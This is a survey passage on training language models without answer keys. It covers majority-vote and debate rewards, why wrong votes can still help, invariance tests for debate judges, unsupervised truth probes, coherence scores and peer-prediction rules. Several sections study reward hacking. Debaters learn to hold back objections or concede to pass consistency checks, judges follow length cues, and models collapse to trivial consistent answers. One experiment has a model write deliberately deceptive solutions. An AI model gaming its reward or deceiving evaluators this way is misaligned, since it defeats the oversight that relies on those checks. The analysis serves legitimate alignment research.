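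Samanta and colleagues trained four models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on three collections of mathematics problems: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MathQA (multiple-choice problems). The table shows selected results for the majority answer after a debate, with direct preference optimisation in the last column.

| Model and problems | Before training | Imitation | Matching reward | Preference pairs |
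|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH | 32.8% | 34.1% | 45.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 74.0% | 66.3% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3B, MathQA | 21.6% | 40.1% | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Phi 4B, MATH | 44.4% | 45.5% | 49.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2B, MATH | 32.4% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 42.6% |

Unanimous agreement among three copies of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model also rose, from 13% of GSM8K problems before training to 43% afterwards. With the matching reward, labels from debate worked about as well as true answers. Llama 8B scored 44.8% on MATH with debate labels and 48.6% with true answers. On GSM8K, it scored 84.2% with debate labels and 83.2% with true answers.

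Some models became less accurate after training. Imitation training lowered Llama 8B's solo accuracy on GSM8K from 58% to 42%, and the matching reward lowered Llama 3B's from 57% to 52%. The largest loss came when the researchers skipped the debate and rewarded the majority answer among independent first attempts. Llama 3B's solo accuracy on GSM8K then fell by 22 percentage points and Llama 8B's by 13.5, whereas both models improved after training on preference pairs from debates.

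That comparison changes the training method along with the labels. In a fairer comparison, where both versions train on preference pairs, the debate version gained more in all eight combinations of model and problem set. For Llama 8B on MATH, it gained 17.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the other version. But models in the debate version also saw the other copies' reasoning during training, so the better labels may not explain the whole difference.

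Part of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. Samanta and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and untrained models often reached the limit before stating an answer. Qwen initially scored 0.5% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Random guessing would score 25%, so most of its responses cannot have contained a readable answer. The researchers report that the gains persist when they lift the limit and attribute most of the improvement to better reasoning.

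MACA prevents the easiest kind of collapse because the researchers record the majority answers before training starts. A model that answered 0 to everything would match only on questions whose recorded majority answer was 0. But any mistakes in the recorded answers also remain throughout training, and Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify biases a model already has.

### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

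Sharpening cannot account for all the good results. If training only sharpened the model's answers, each question would keep its original majority answer, and the majority's accuracy could not improve. Yet an early experiment with the majority-vote reward raised a Qwen model's majority accuracy on a standard test from 66.4% to 85.2%, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

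Their explanation is that training combines the effects of many questions. For each question, the algorithm computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to earn more reward on that question. It then adds up the gradients for a whole batch of questions and changes the parameters once. Wilson and colleagues found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Rewarding a wrong majority answer therefore has little influence even on the model's output for that question, because the gradients from the rest of the batch outweigh it.

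The damage depends on whether the errors from wrong labels point the same way. The sum of 256 equal-sized errors is 256 times as long as one error if they all point in one direction, but only about 16 times as long if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues found that the gradients from true labels shared a direction, while the errors that majority voting introduced were about as unrelated as random noise.

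They tested the idea by corrupting true labels in two ways and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Reversing the same share by a common rule, which picked the longest right solutions and the shortest wrong ones, lowered it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from right answers. Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong and had a cosine of 0.997.

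Rewarding correct majority answers on some questions can thus fix wrong majority answers on others. Wilson and colleagues tracked 134 hard test problems that the model did not train on. The majority answer was wrong on 66 at the start. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

The answer key still raised majority accuracy more on the full test of 500 problems, from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for the majority-vote reward. The gap between reward and accuracy also widened from 9 to 15 percentage points under the majority-vote reward, but hardly changed with the answer key. These runs lasted only about 20 steps, whereas the collapses on DAPO took hundreds. Once a model answers 0 to every question, its errors are as strongly shared as they can be. How errors that start out unrelated come to share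 a direction remains unexplained.

The findings also count against recording majorities in advance, as MACA does. Wilson and colleagues report that labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the improvement that true labels would bring. A developer may have to choose between fresh labels, which can shift as the model changes, and prerecorded labels, which improve the model less.

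### Small problem sets and well-prepared models

He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. In an extreme test, they picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became fully confident in its wrong answers to those problems, yet its accuracy on two separate contests improved. Their explanation is that a model can memorise a few answers without changing how it behaves in general. The model trained on 32 problems had drifted about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512.

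Wilson and colleagues expect problems when the same questions are repeated until errors on them accumulate, which seems to conflict with this view. The two views are compatible if the errors stay confined to the memorised questions, but neither group tested that. Better results on other questions would be little help to a developer who cares about the memorised ones.

The model's earlier training matters too. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised in mathematics improved with the majority-vote reward. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model normally gained nothing, but it improved when the researchers first trained it on solutions with written-out reasoning. It improved further when they also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. The same preparation without the written-out reasoning did not help. Rewarding self-agreement seems to work best for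 models that already reason well about the subject, since their majority answers are more often right for good reasons.

### How a question settles on one answer

The theorem on sharpening assumes that the original majority always wins, but with few samples another answer can win by chance. In the earlier example, the wrong answer had a probability of 45% and the right one 35%. If the remaining 20% is scattered over many answers, the right answer would come first in about 38% of eight-sample votes. Each win makes it slightly more likely in the next vote, so early wins by chance can put it permanently ahead.

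Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the odds. In their simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and

probability that the runner-up wins ≈ probability that *Z* > gap / (σ√η)

where *Z* is a standard normal variable, the gap is the difference between the two leading answers' starting scores, η is the size of each training step and σ measures the noise in the votes. With smaller steps, more votes take place before the outcome is settled. Luck then averages out and the initial leader wins more reliably.

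They compared their theory with real training on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options and a single-letter answer. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. None of the 1,792 decided questions that they kept training on later changed its answer.

In a real network the answers share parameters, so reinforcing one answer also affects the others, and the simple formula predicted outcomes badly. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training and used it to simulate how the answers would compete. Their simulations predicted outcomes better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Training on one question also affected the others. When the network trained on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when it trained on each question alone.

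A developer could use such forecasts to find the questions whose outcome is still open and use limited human labels on those. The method has so far worked only for single-letter answers, and long written arguments may behave differently.

### Keeping minority answers alive

Another remedy is to pay the model for variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, add a bonus for rare answers to the majority-vote reward:

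bonus = −*c* × log(share of the samples that gave this answer)

For eight samples, we can work out how large the coefficient *c* has to be. Suppose seven give the leading answer and one gives another.

1. Each of the seven earns 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of *c* × log(8/7), or 0.13*c*.
2. The lone dissenter earns only its bonus, *c* × log 8, or 2.08*c*.
3. The two are equal when 1 = *c* × log 7, so *c* is about 0.51.

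Below that value, the leading answer eventually replaces all the others, and above it, the rare answer becomes more common. The calculation applies when the developer adds the bonus before the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of samples. If the bonus is added after the rescaling, *c* has to be two to three times larger.

Hwang and Hwang tried this on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked collapsed onto a single answer within 200 steps. With *c* at 0.6, at most 2% did. The right answer also appeared at least once among 32 attempts on 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without the bonus.

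A single attempt, however, was right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it. Variety therefore helps only if something else picks out the right answer. When the researchers had a separately trained model choose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The same selection method gave 60.3% for the model before any of this training, so training with or without the bonus had made the pool of answers less useful to a good selector.

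They also prove that, for a model that treats each question separately, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. If the wrong answer starts ahead of the right one, it stays ahead. To correct a wrong majority, training needs information other than popularity to tell the answers apart, such as from a verifier that can reject a consistent mistake.

### When the starting majority is an opinion

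Nobody has a verifier for the road charge. Suppose a model favours the charge in 60% of its answers. With the same penalty as before, one round of optimisation would raise that to 92% and another to 99%. Verdict consistency would then look excellent, even though the model had considered no new arguments.

In mathematics, the majority answer is some evidence of the correct one, because a problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so mistakes tend to scatter. On a yes-or-no policy question, all mistakes fall on the same answer. The majority may reflect the balance of reasons, but it may also reflect the texts a model learned from or the preferences of the people who rated its earlier answers.

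Such leanings are likely to recur across questions. A model whose earlier training biased it against new charges might tend to answer against the road charge, a sugar tax and higher parking fees. The majority votes on these questions would then all push the parameters in the same direction, much as the length-based rule did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. They expect self-generated labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions. But their test compares each update with the one that true labels would give, so it works only on questions that have true labels.

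The majority answer at the start of training could also be an evasion. In the tests with the No-Consensus Benchmark, models answered most controversial questions neutrally. Rewarding self-agreement could turn that habit into the policy equivalent of answering 0, such as saying that both sides have a point. That reply fits any question, so a model that always gives it is always consistent.

Training on debates would add a further problem, because MACA with preference pairs trains the model against minority solutions. In mathematics those solutions usually contain mistakes, but in a debate about the road charge, the minority solution might be the one that gave serious weight to the effect on shift workers. The model would then learn to leave that effect out.

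If the model is nearly evenly split, chance in the first few votes may decide the verdict. Two training runs could end in opposite verdicts, each perfectly consistent. A developer can check for this by repeating the training with different random samples. If the runs disagree, the confidence came from noise. If they agree, the developer has learned only which way the model leaned at the start, and could have learned that with less compute by counting its answers before training.

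A bonus for rare answers would keep the model giving both verdicts. It can't correct a wrong majority, but that matters less when there may be no single right answer. However, the split between verdicts depends on the size of the bonus as well as on the question. In Hwang and Hwang's experiments, a coefficient of 0.6 left the leading answer with an average share of 56–67%, and larger coefficients lowered that share. If a model splits 60–40 on the road charge after such training, the split may reflect the developer's choice of coefficient more than the strength of the case on each side.

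## Rewarding verdicts that survive swaps, rewording and coherence tests

Checking whether verdicts are consistent across runs cannot reveal a bias that affects every run, such as a judge's preference for the first speaker. Invariance tests can reveal such a bias, but rewarding debaters for passing them gives the debaters a reason to keep the verdict from changing, which they can do without sound arguments.

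### Five tests of a debate

To test the effect of speaking order, the debaters argue the question again with the other side opening. A changed verdict shows that the judge favors the first or last speaker. Debaters rewarded for getting the same verdict in both orders have a reason to stop answering each other, because a prepared speech works in either position but a rebuttal works only after the claim it rebuts.

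In a side swap, the debaters exchange positions to test whether the judge favors a debater rather than an answer. The test reveals little when one model plays both parts, since the two debaters are equally skilled. If the debaters differ and both earn a bonus when the same answer wins twice, they can easily earn it if whoever defends the less popular answer concedes.

*Strength.* The developer gives one side an advantage, such as submitting the best of 16 drafts against an opponent's only draft, and then gives the other side the same advantage. Suppose the road charge wins 80% of the votes when its supporter has the advantage and 30% when its opponent does. The 50-point gap measures how far skill moves the verdict. Some gap is desirable, because better arguments should sometimes change a judge's mind. A debater rewarded for closing the gap could hold back its best objection. Where there is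 an answer key, the developer can instead check that the advantage helps the right answer more than the wrong one.

To test whether wording affects the verdict, the developer rephrases the question, for example from "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?" to "Should drivers pay for the road space they use?" If the verdict changes, the judge may be swayed by framing. But the second version arguably adds an argument, so someone has to decide which rewordings are neutral. A debater rewarded for stable verdicts could open every debate by restating the question in the same loaded terms. The verdict would then stay the same however the developer worded the question, because the same framing would bias the judge every time.

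In the negation test, the developer asks whether the city should introduce the charge, and then whether it should refrain. A judge biased towards answering "yes" will contradict itself. Rewarding debaters for passing this test may help, since one easy way to pass is to name the policy they support instead of saying "yes" or "no".

### What passing all five leaves open

Imagine five judges who each follow one crude rule. The debater who answers "yes" normally speaks first, and the debaters differ in skill.

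| The judge votes for | Order | Sides | Strength | Wording | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first speaker | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| The more skilful debater | passes | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Whoever answers "yes" | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| The longer case, if one answer always takes longer to defend | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
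| The answer most people already favour | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Each test rules out only dependence on the feature it varies. The judge who follows length passes because no test changes which answer has the longer case. A developer could catch this judge by cutting both cases to the same number of words, but would first have to suspect that length mattered. The judge who follows popular opinion can pass without listening to the debate, as can any judge who decides only from prior beliefs.

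### Making the judge invariant instead

A developer can remove some biases without rewarding debaters for invariance. Irving and colleagues propose holding each debate in both orders, which does this for speaking order if the developer averages the results. Suppose the debater supporting the charge wins 75% of the votes when speaking first and 55% when speaking second. That debater's reward is then 0.65 and the opponent's is 0.35. The game is still constant-sum, and neither debater gains by making the two verdicts match. If the judge responds only to speaking order, every debate averages 0.5 and the debaters learn nothing, which is better than learning to exploit the bias.

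Another option is to train the judge. The developer shows it two versions of a fixed transcript and rewards it for giving the same verdict on both. The debaters cannot adapt to the judge during this stage, but the judge can game the reward by ignoring the transcript. The developer therefore also needs pairs on which the verdict *should* change, such as a transcript with and without its decisive argument. When debate training resumes, the debaters will be rewarded for exploiting whatever biases the judge still has, which may include length bias.

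### A negation test inside the model

Researchers have studied the limits of such tests most closely in work that looks for truth inside language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model has learned even when its answers are false. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and attached each answer in turn. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text, and trained a small classifier called a probe to turn them into a probability that the statement is true. The probe saw no labels. Its training minimised

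loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

where *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probabilities that the "yes" and "no" statements are true. The squared difference is zero when the two add up to one. The other term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a model other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition.

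Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can satisfy a coherence test by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h* gives probabilities that sum to 1 for every question, even though they depend only on the letter count.

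1. The squared difference is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0.
2. Either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero, so the other term is also zero.

The probe has the lowest possible loss even though it only counts letters. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can compute every such property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features training finds.

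The experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When each prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many perfectly separated the prompts by their last word. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review.

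Another experiment left out Alice's opinion of the text being classified, but included earlier examples in which she misclassified texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the probes track a character's beliefs. In the film-review test, for instance, a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

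The consistency condition may have had little effect on the predictions. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which activations vary most made similar predictions. Both methods seem to find the most prominent feature, which is sometimes truth.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to rule out random words but not the beliefs of other people. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can also be coherent. By the same reasoning, a judge model's verdicts on the road charge could survive swaps, rewording and negation if it decided as a particular newspaper columnist would.

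### Adding more kinds of consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to this problem with a stronger condition. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole set of statements true or false and searches for the labels with the highest

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well a pretrained model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Labels contradict each other when, for example, two different answers to one mathematics problem are both labelled true. Without a penalty for contradictions, the search can give every statement the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict. This almost always happened when the researchers removed the penalty on a task of comparing two responses to a user.

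Models trained on the resulting labels did almost as well as models trained on true ones. They scored 77.0% at checking mathematics solutions, compared with 78.1% for true labels and 67.0% for the method of Burns and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9%, 92.0% and 63.0%. Wen and colleagues also built an unsupervised reward model and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

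The method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, where it did no better than guessing.

Some of the success may come from easy test conditions. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods nearly matched these results on several of the same datasets. They also found a possible leak in the TruthfulQA experiment, where the contradiction check used information about which answers had the same correct label. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal that others were false.

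When they ran the original code on the comparisons of responses, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. They did not report the peak as the result because finding it requires an answer key.

The same group tested the method of Burns and colleagues and several others, including a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen mathematics solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Rewriting one solution in a different tense lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 2 points, presumably because tense is less prominent to the model than someone's opinion.

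They also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Combining many probes helped here but did not solve the problem in general.

The experiment closest to the road charge example mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims, which have no agreed answer. Some methods ranked the solutions well, but every unsupervised method was about as confident on politics as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, but the experiment shows that a coherence method can sort political claims confidently even when there is no truth to find.

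### Agreement across reworded questions

Coherence can also serve as a reward during training. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the majority-vote reward to use two versions of each question. The model answers the original and a reworded version several times each. An answer to either version earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer to the other.

Suppose a model usually answers 12 to the original question and 15, the right answer, to the reworded version. Training rewards each version for matching the usual answer to the other, so it rewards 15 on the original and 12 on the reworded version. These rewards push the model in opposite directions, which makes the mistake less likely to become entrenched. If the model usually answers 12 to both, training rewards the wrong answer on both, and the rewording gives no protection.

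The table shows accuracy in per cent on four mathematics tests, for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Majority vote across rewordings | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

Rewording helped on three of the four tests. Better reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the huge gain on GSM8K, because the untrained model scored far higher on MATH500, which has harder problems. Zhang and colleagues also report that training stayed stable with rewording but collapsed with other label-free rewards. They think this is because it is harder to find a trivial answer that works for both versions of a question.

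However, answering 0 to everything also works across rewordings. He and colleagues class this reward among those that sharpen a model's starting preferences, so rewording may delay the collapse without removing its cause. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the labels still come from the model in training. In another version, a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the labels, so a new trick takes longer to affect them.

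### Forecasts that fit together

A developer can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, but can check before then whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that traffic will fall by a tenth in the first year of the road charge, and also a 60% chance that it will not. A trader could sell the model a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1, whatever happens.

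*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Daniel Paleka and colleagues, 2024) scores a model by the profit a trader could make from inconsistencies in its forecasts. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, so the score is useful for comparing forecasters. This does not show that training on the score would improve their forecasts.

A forecaster rewarded for passing the negation check could give every event a 50% chance. A check on three mutually exclusive outcomes would catch this, since the probabilities would add up to 150%. But no set of such checks can catch a forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly consistent with each other and still inaccurate, because detecting that requires comparing the forecasts with actual outcomes.

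### Coherence as a score for arguments

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic theory. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives the whole set. The most coherent set may not contain the most popular answer to each question. In the paper's example, mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for burgers or for chips, but using it on both is the most probable combination.

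One paper treats debate without a judge as a search for coherence, because each debater keeps rewriting its argument in response to the other's. Its main theorem is that, when some labels are available, favouring coherence under the best available model of the data maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The paper stresses that a better lower bound need not mean better results in practice.

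In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to mathematics problems. A small Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored the deceptive solutions higher when it judged them directly. But the honest solutions scored higher on coherence, measured by how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. The researchers suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid truths that would expose it, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. They conclude that plausibility across many related contexts is equivalent to truthfulness. The experiment cannot support so strong a claim, because GPT-5 was following a prompt and had not been trained against the coherence score. The researchers say it is unclear whether the score would detect adversarially trained deception.

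In Qiu and colleagues' own optimisation experiment, a small Llama model started at 24.9% accuracy on primary-school mathematics and repeatedly revised its answers to make them consistent with each other. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9% across runs, then fell to an average of 35.6% by the last of 40 rounds. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but choosing when to stop again requires some way to measure accuracy.

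One objection is that coherence may lead to a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining already makes most such theories improbable, but leave open whether this is enough to pick out a single best set of beliefs. The reply is less reassuring on the road charge, because the training text contains several coherent political outlooks and coherence alone cannot choose among them.

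In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe ArgRank, a score that automatically rates the parties to a debate. It draws on coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, and on measures of authority from network theory. They fine-tuned a language model, DebateGPT, through self-play to do well on this score, using mostly synthetic data. They note that judging arguments by whether they persuade an audience can turn debate into sophistry, which is one reason to look beyond persuasion.

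A coherence score can also reward empty repetition. Suppose the score used PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, so that each statement gained authority from the statements that support it. One debater makes the same claim about the road charge in three different ways, and each version supports the other two. The opponent raises three objections: the cost to shift workers, the lack of night buses and the effect on small shops. None of these supports another. With PageRank's usual settings, the restatements receive 87% of the total authority and the objections 13%.

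Training on such a score would reward repetition over new considerations. A developer could merge statements that mean the same thing, but a debater could then make three different false claims that support one another. Bricman and colleagues say their benchmarks revealed both fundamental issues and opportunities for improvement.

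## Peer prediction: rewarding agreement beyond chance

Two judges may agree because both followed the debate closely or because both say "yes" to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa helps tell these cases apart by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. *Peer prediction* uses the same idea to reward judges. It comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that lead self-interested people to serve the rule-maker's purpose. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check.

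### Subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a simple rule for tasks such as students marking one another's work. It compares two judges at a time:

score = *A* − *B*

*A* is how often the two judges give the same verdict on the same question. *B* is how often one judge's verdict on one question matches the other's verdict on a different question. These matches cannot reflect anything about a particular question, so *B* estimates how often the judges would agree regardless of the question.

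Suppose two judges hear debates on many city policies, agree on 80% of the questions, and each vote "yes" 60% of the time. Their verdicts on different questions match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so their score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. Two judges who always vote "yes" agree on every question, but their verdicts also always match across different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Judges who toss coins also score 0 on average.

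Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every question has a right answer. If each judge finds it with probability *p*, independently of the other, and "yes" is right on a fraction *h* of the questions, the expected score is

2(2*p* − 1)² × *h*(1 − *h*)

The two judges in the example could be right 89% of the time on questions where "yes" is right 63% of the time. If they were right 95% of the time, their score would rise from 0.28 to 0.38, so the rule rewards accuracy without an answer key. However, if both judges always reported the opposite of what they believe, they would get the same score as if they reported honestly, because replacing *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the formula unchanged.

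Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that all judges making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning no judge gains by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium pays the judges more. If each question has even a small chance of including a trustworthy judge, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

The proof assumes that judges do not know whom the rule compares them with and so cannot collude. It also assumes that a judge who makes no effort can only guess at random. Neither assumption fits AI judges well, since copies of one model can act alike without communicating, and a judge who makes no effort can usually rely on some easy cue instead of guessing.

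### When judges follow an irrelevant cue

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) based their objection on such shortcuts in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students marking an essay can all see its length and grammatical mistakes at a glance, so they can all base their marks on these features without reading the argument.

Suppose both judges vote for whichever side has the longer opening speech, and the "yes" side has the longer one in half the debates. Their verdicts always match on the same question and match half the time on different questions. Their score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, well above the honest judges' 0.28. Kappa has the same weakness, since it is 0.58 for the honest judges and 1 for the judges who follow length.

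Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every rule that uses only the judges' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how honest reports would be distributed. Such a rule may reward honest verdicts more than verdicts based on a cue in one setting. But because it depends only on the pattern of verdicts, it will reward following the cue more in a setting where the two patterns are swapped. If careful judging also takes effort, judges can do better by following the cue even when the two patterns are identical. For any such rule, there are therefore settings in which every judge would be better off if they all ignored the merits. An AI judge does not get tired, but comparing lengths may still be easier for it to learn than weighing arguments.

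Their remedy is to compare some verdicts with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. They show that, under fairly general conditions, motivating honest effort takes fewer of these spot checks when judges receive a fixed payment for unchecked verdicts than when they receive a peer prediction reward.

The judges in the example show why. Suppose careful judging takes effort equivalent to 0.05 points per question, and the trusted evaluator's verdicts resemble those of another honest judge. If the same rule scores the checked verdicts, an honest judge gets 0.28 on average and a judge who follows length gets 0.

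1. With a fixed payment for unchecked verdicts, honesty pays whenever 0.28 × the checking rate exceeds 0.05. Checking 18% of verdicts is enough.
2. With peer prediction for unchecked verdicts, a group of honest judges earns 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 each. A group that follows length earns 0.50 × (1 − the checking rate). The honest group earns more only if the trusted evaluator checks over 54% of verdicts.

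With the fixed payment, each judge has a reason to be honest whatever the others do. Peer prediction adds a reward for agreeing with the other judges, which the spot checks then have to outweigh.

### Paying only for what the cue leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accept the objection and change the rule. Their example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects a reward for agreement has a reason to say Florida.

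Their solution is to reward only agreement that the easily obtained information cannot explain. In the simplest version, we estimate *B* from questions on which the cue is the same. Among debates in which the "yes" side spoke longer, two judges who follow length agree on every question, but their verdicts also match across different questions, so their score falls from 0.50 to 0. If length has nothing to do with the merits, the honest judges still score 0.28.

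A worked example from Kong and Schoenebeck shows how little of the agreement between evaluators may concern an essay's quality. Evaluators can assess the essay's length, writing and quality. Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information, which is zero when two assessments are unrelated, to measure how much one evaluator's assessment reveals about another's.

| What it reveals about another evaluator's assessment | Mutual information |
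|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 |
| Writing, beyond length | 0.2218 |
| Quality, beyond length and writing | 0.0115 |

An evaluator who checks only length and writing captures nearly 99% of the information a careful reader would. To make careful reading worthwhile at the lowest cost, Kong and Schoenebeck give quality a weight of about 424, compared with 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. A weight that large would magnify any error in estimating a quantity as small as 0.0115.

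The method assumes that people with more expertise know what people with less would say. That is plausible for Maine and Florida, and for a careful reader who can also see the spelling mistakes. Some versions also require the designer to know which information takes little effort to get and which is valuable. Others learn this from the reports but need many questions. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes the approach as a partial solution. The method still rewards agreement that comes from a cue nobody reports or suspects.

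In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) disagree more directly with Gao and colleagues, saying they "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They simulated 50 workers who labelled 500 items and were paid according to how their scores ranked. At a moderate level of effort, counting simple matches between workers motivated them better than checking 60% of the labels against the truth. An extension of the rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh did slightly worse than checking 50%.

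However, the simulated workers always reported honestly and had no shared cue to follow, and less effort only made their labels more random. The simulation therefore shows that agreement can be an efficient measure of effort when nobody games it, but it does not answer the original objection.

Honest judges can cause difficulties even without a cue. A judge may find the case for the road charge slightly or overwhelmingly stronger, but can only vote "yes" or "no". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Monroe, 2025) shows that when impressions vary continuously, most of the equilibria in the standard theory disappear for several well-known rules. A judge may then gain by changing how strong a case has to be before voting "yes". Monroe proposes a rule with more stable equilibria, which gives the designer more choice over that threshold.

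### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh needs many similar questions to estimate *B*. The *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, works on a single question by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The main part of the reward is

log(share who gave this answer / share that the group predicted)

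Suppose everyone predicts that 75% will say "yes", but only 60% do. Each "yes" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 and each "no" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people expected. The majority-vote reward would have rewarded only "yes". A further term rewards accurate predictions.

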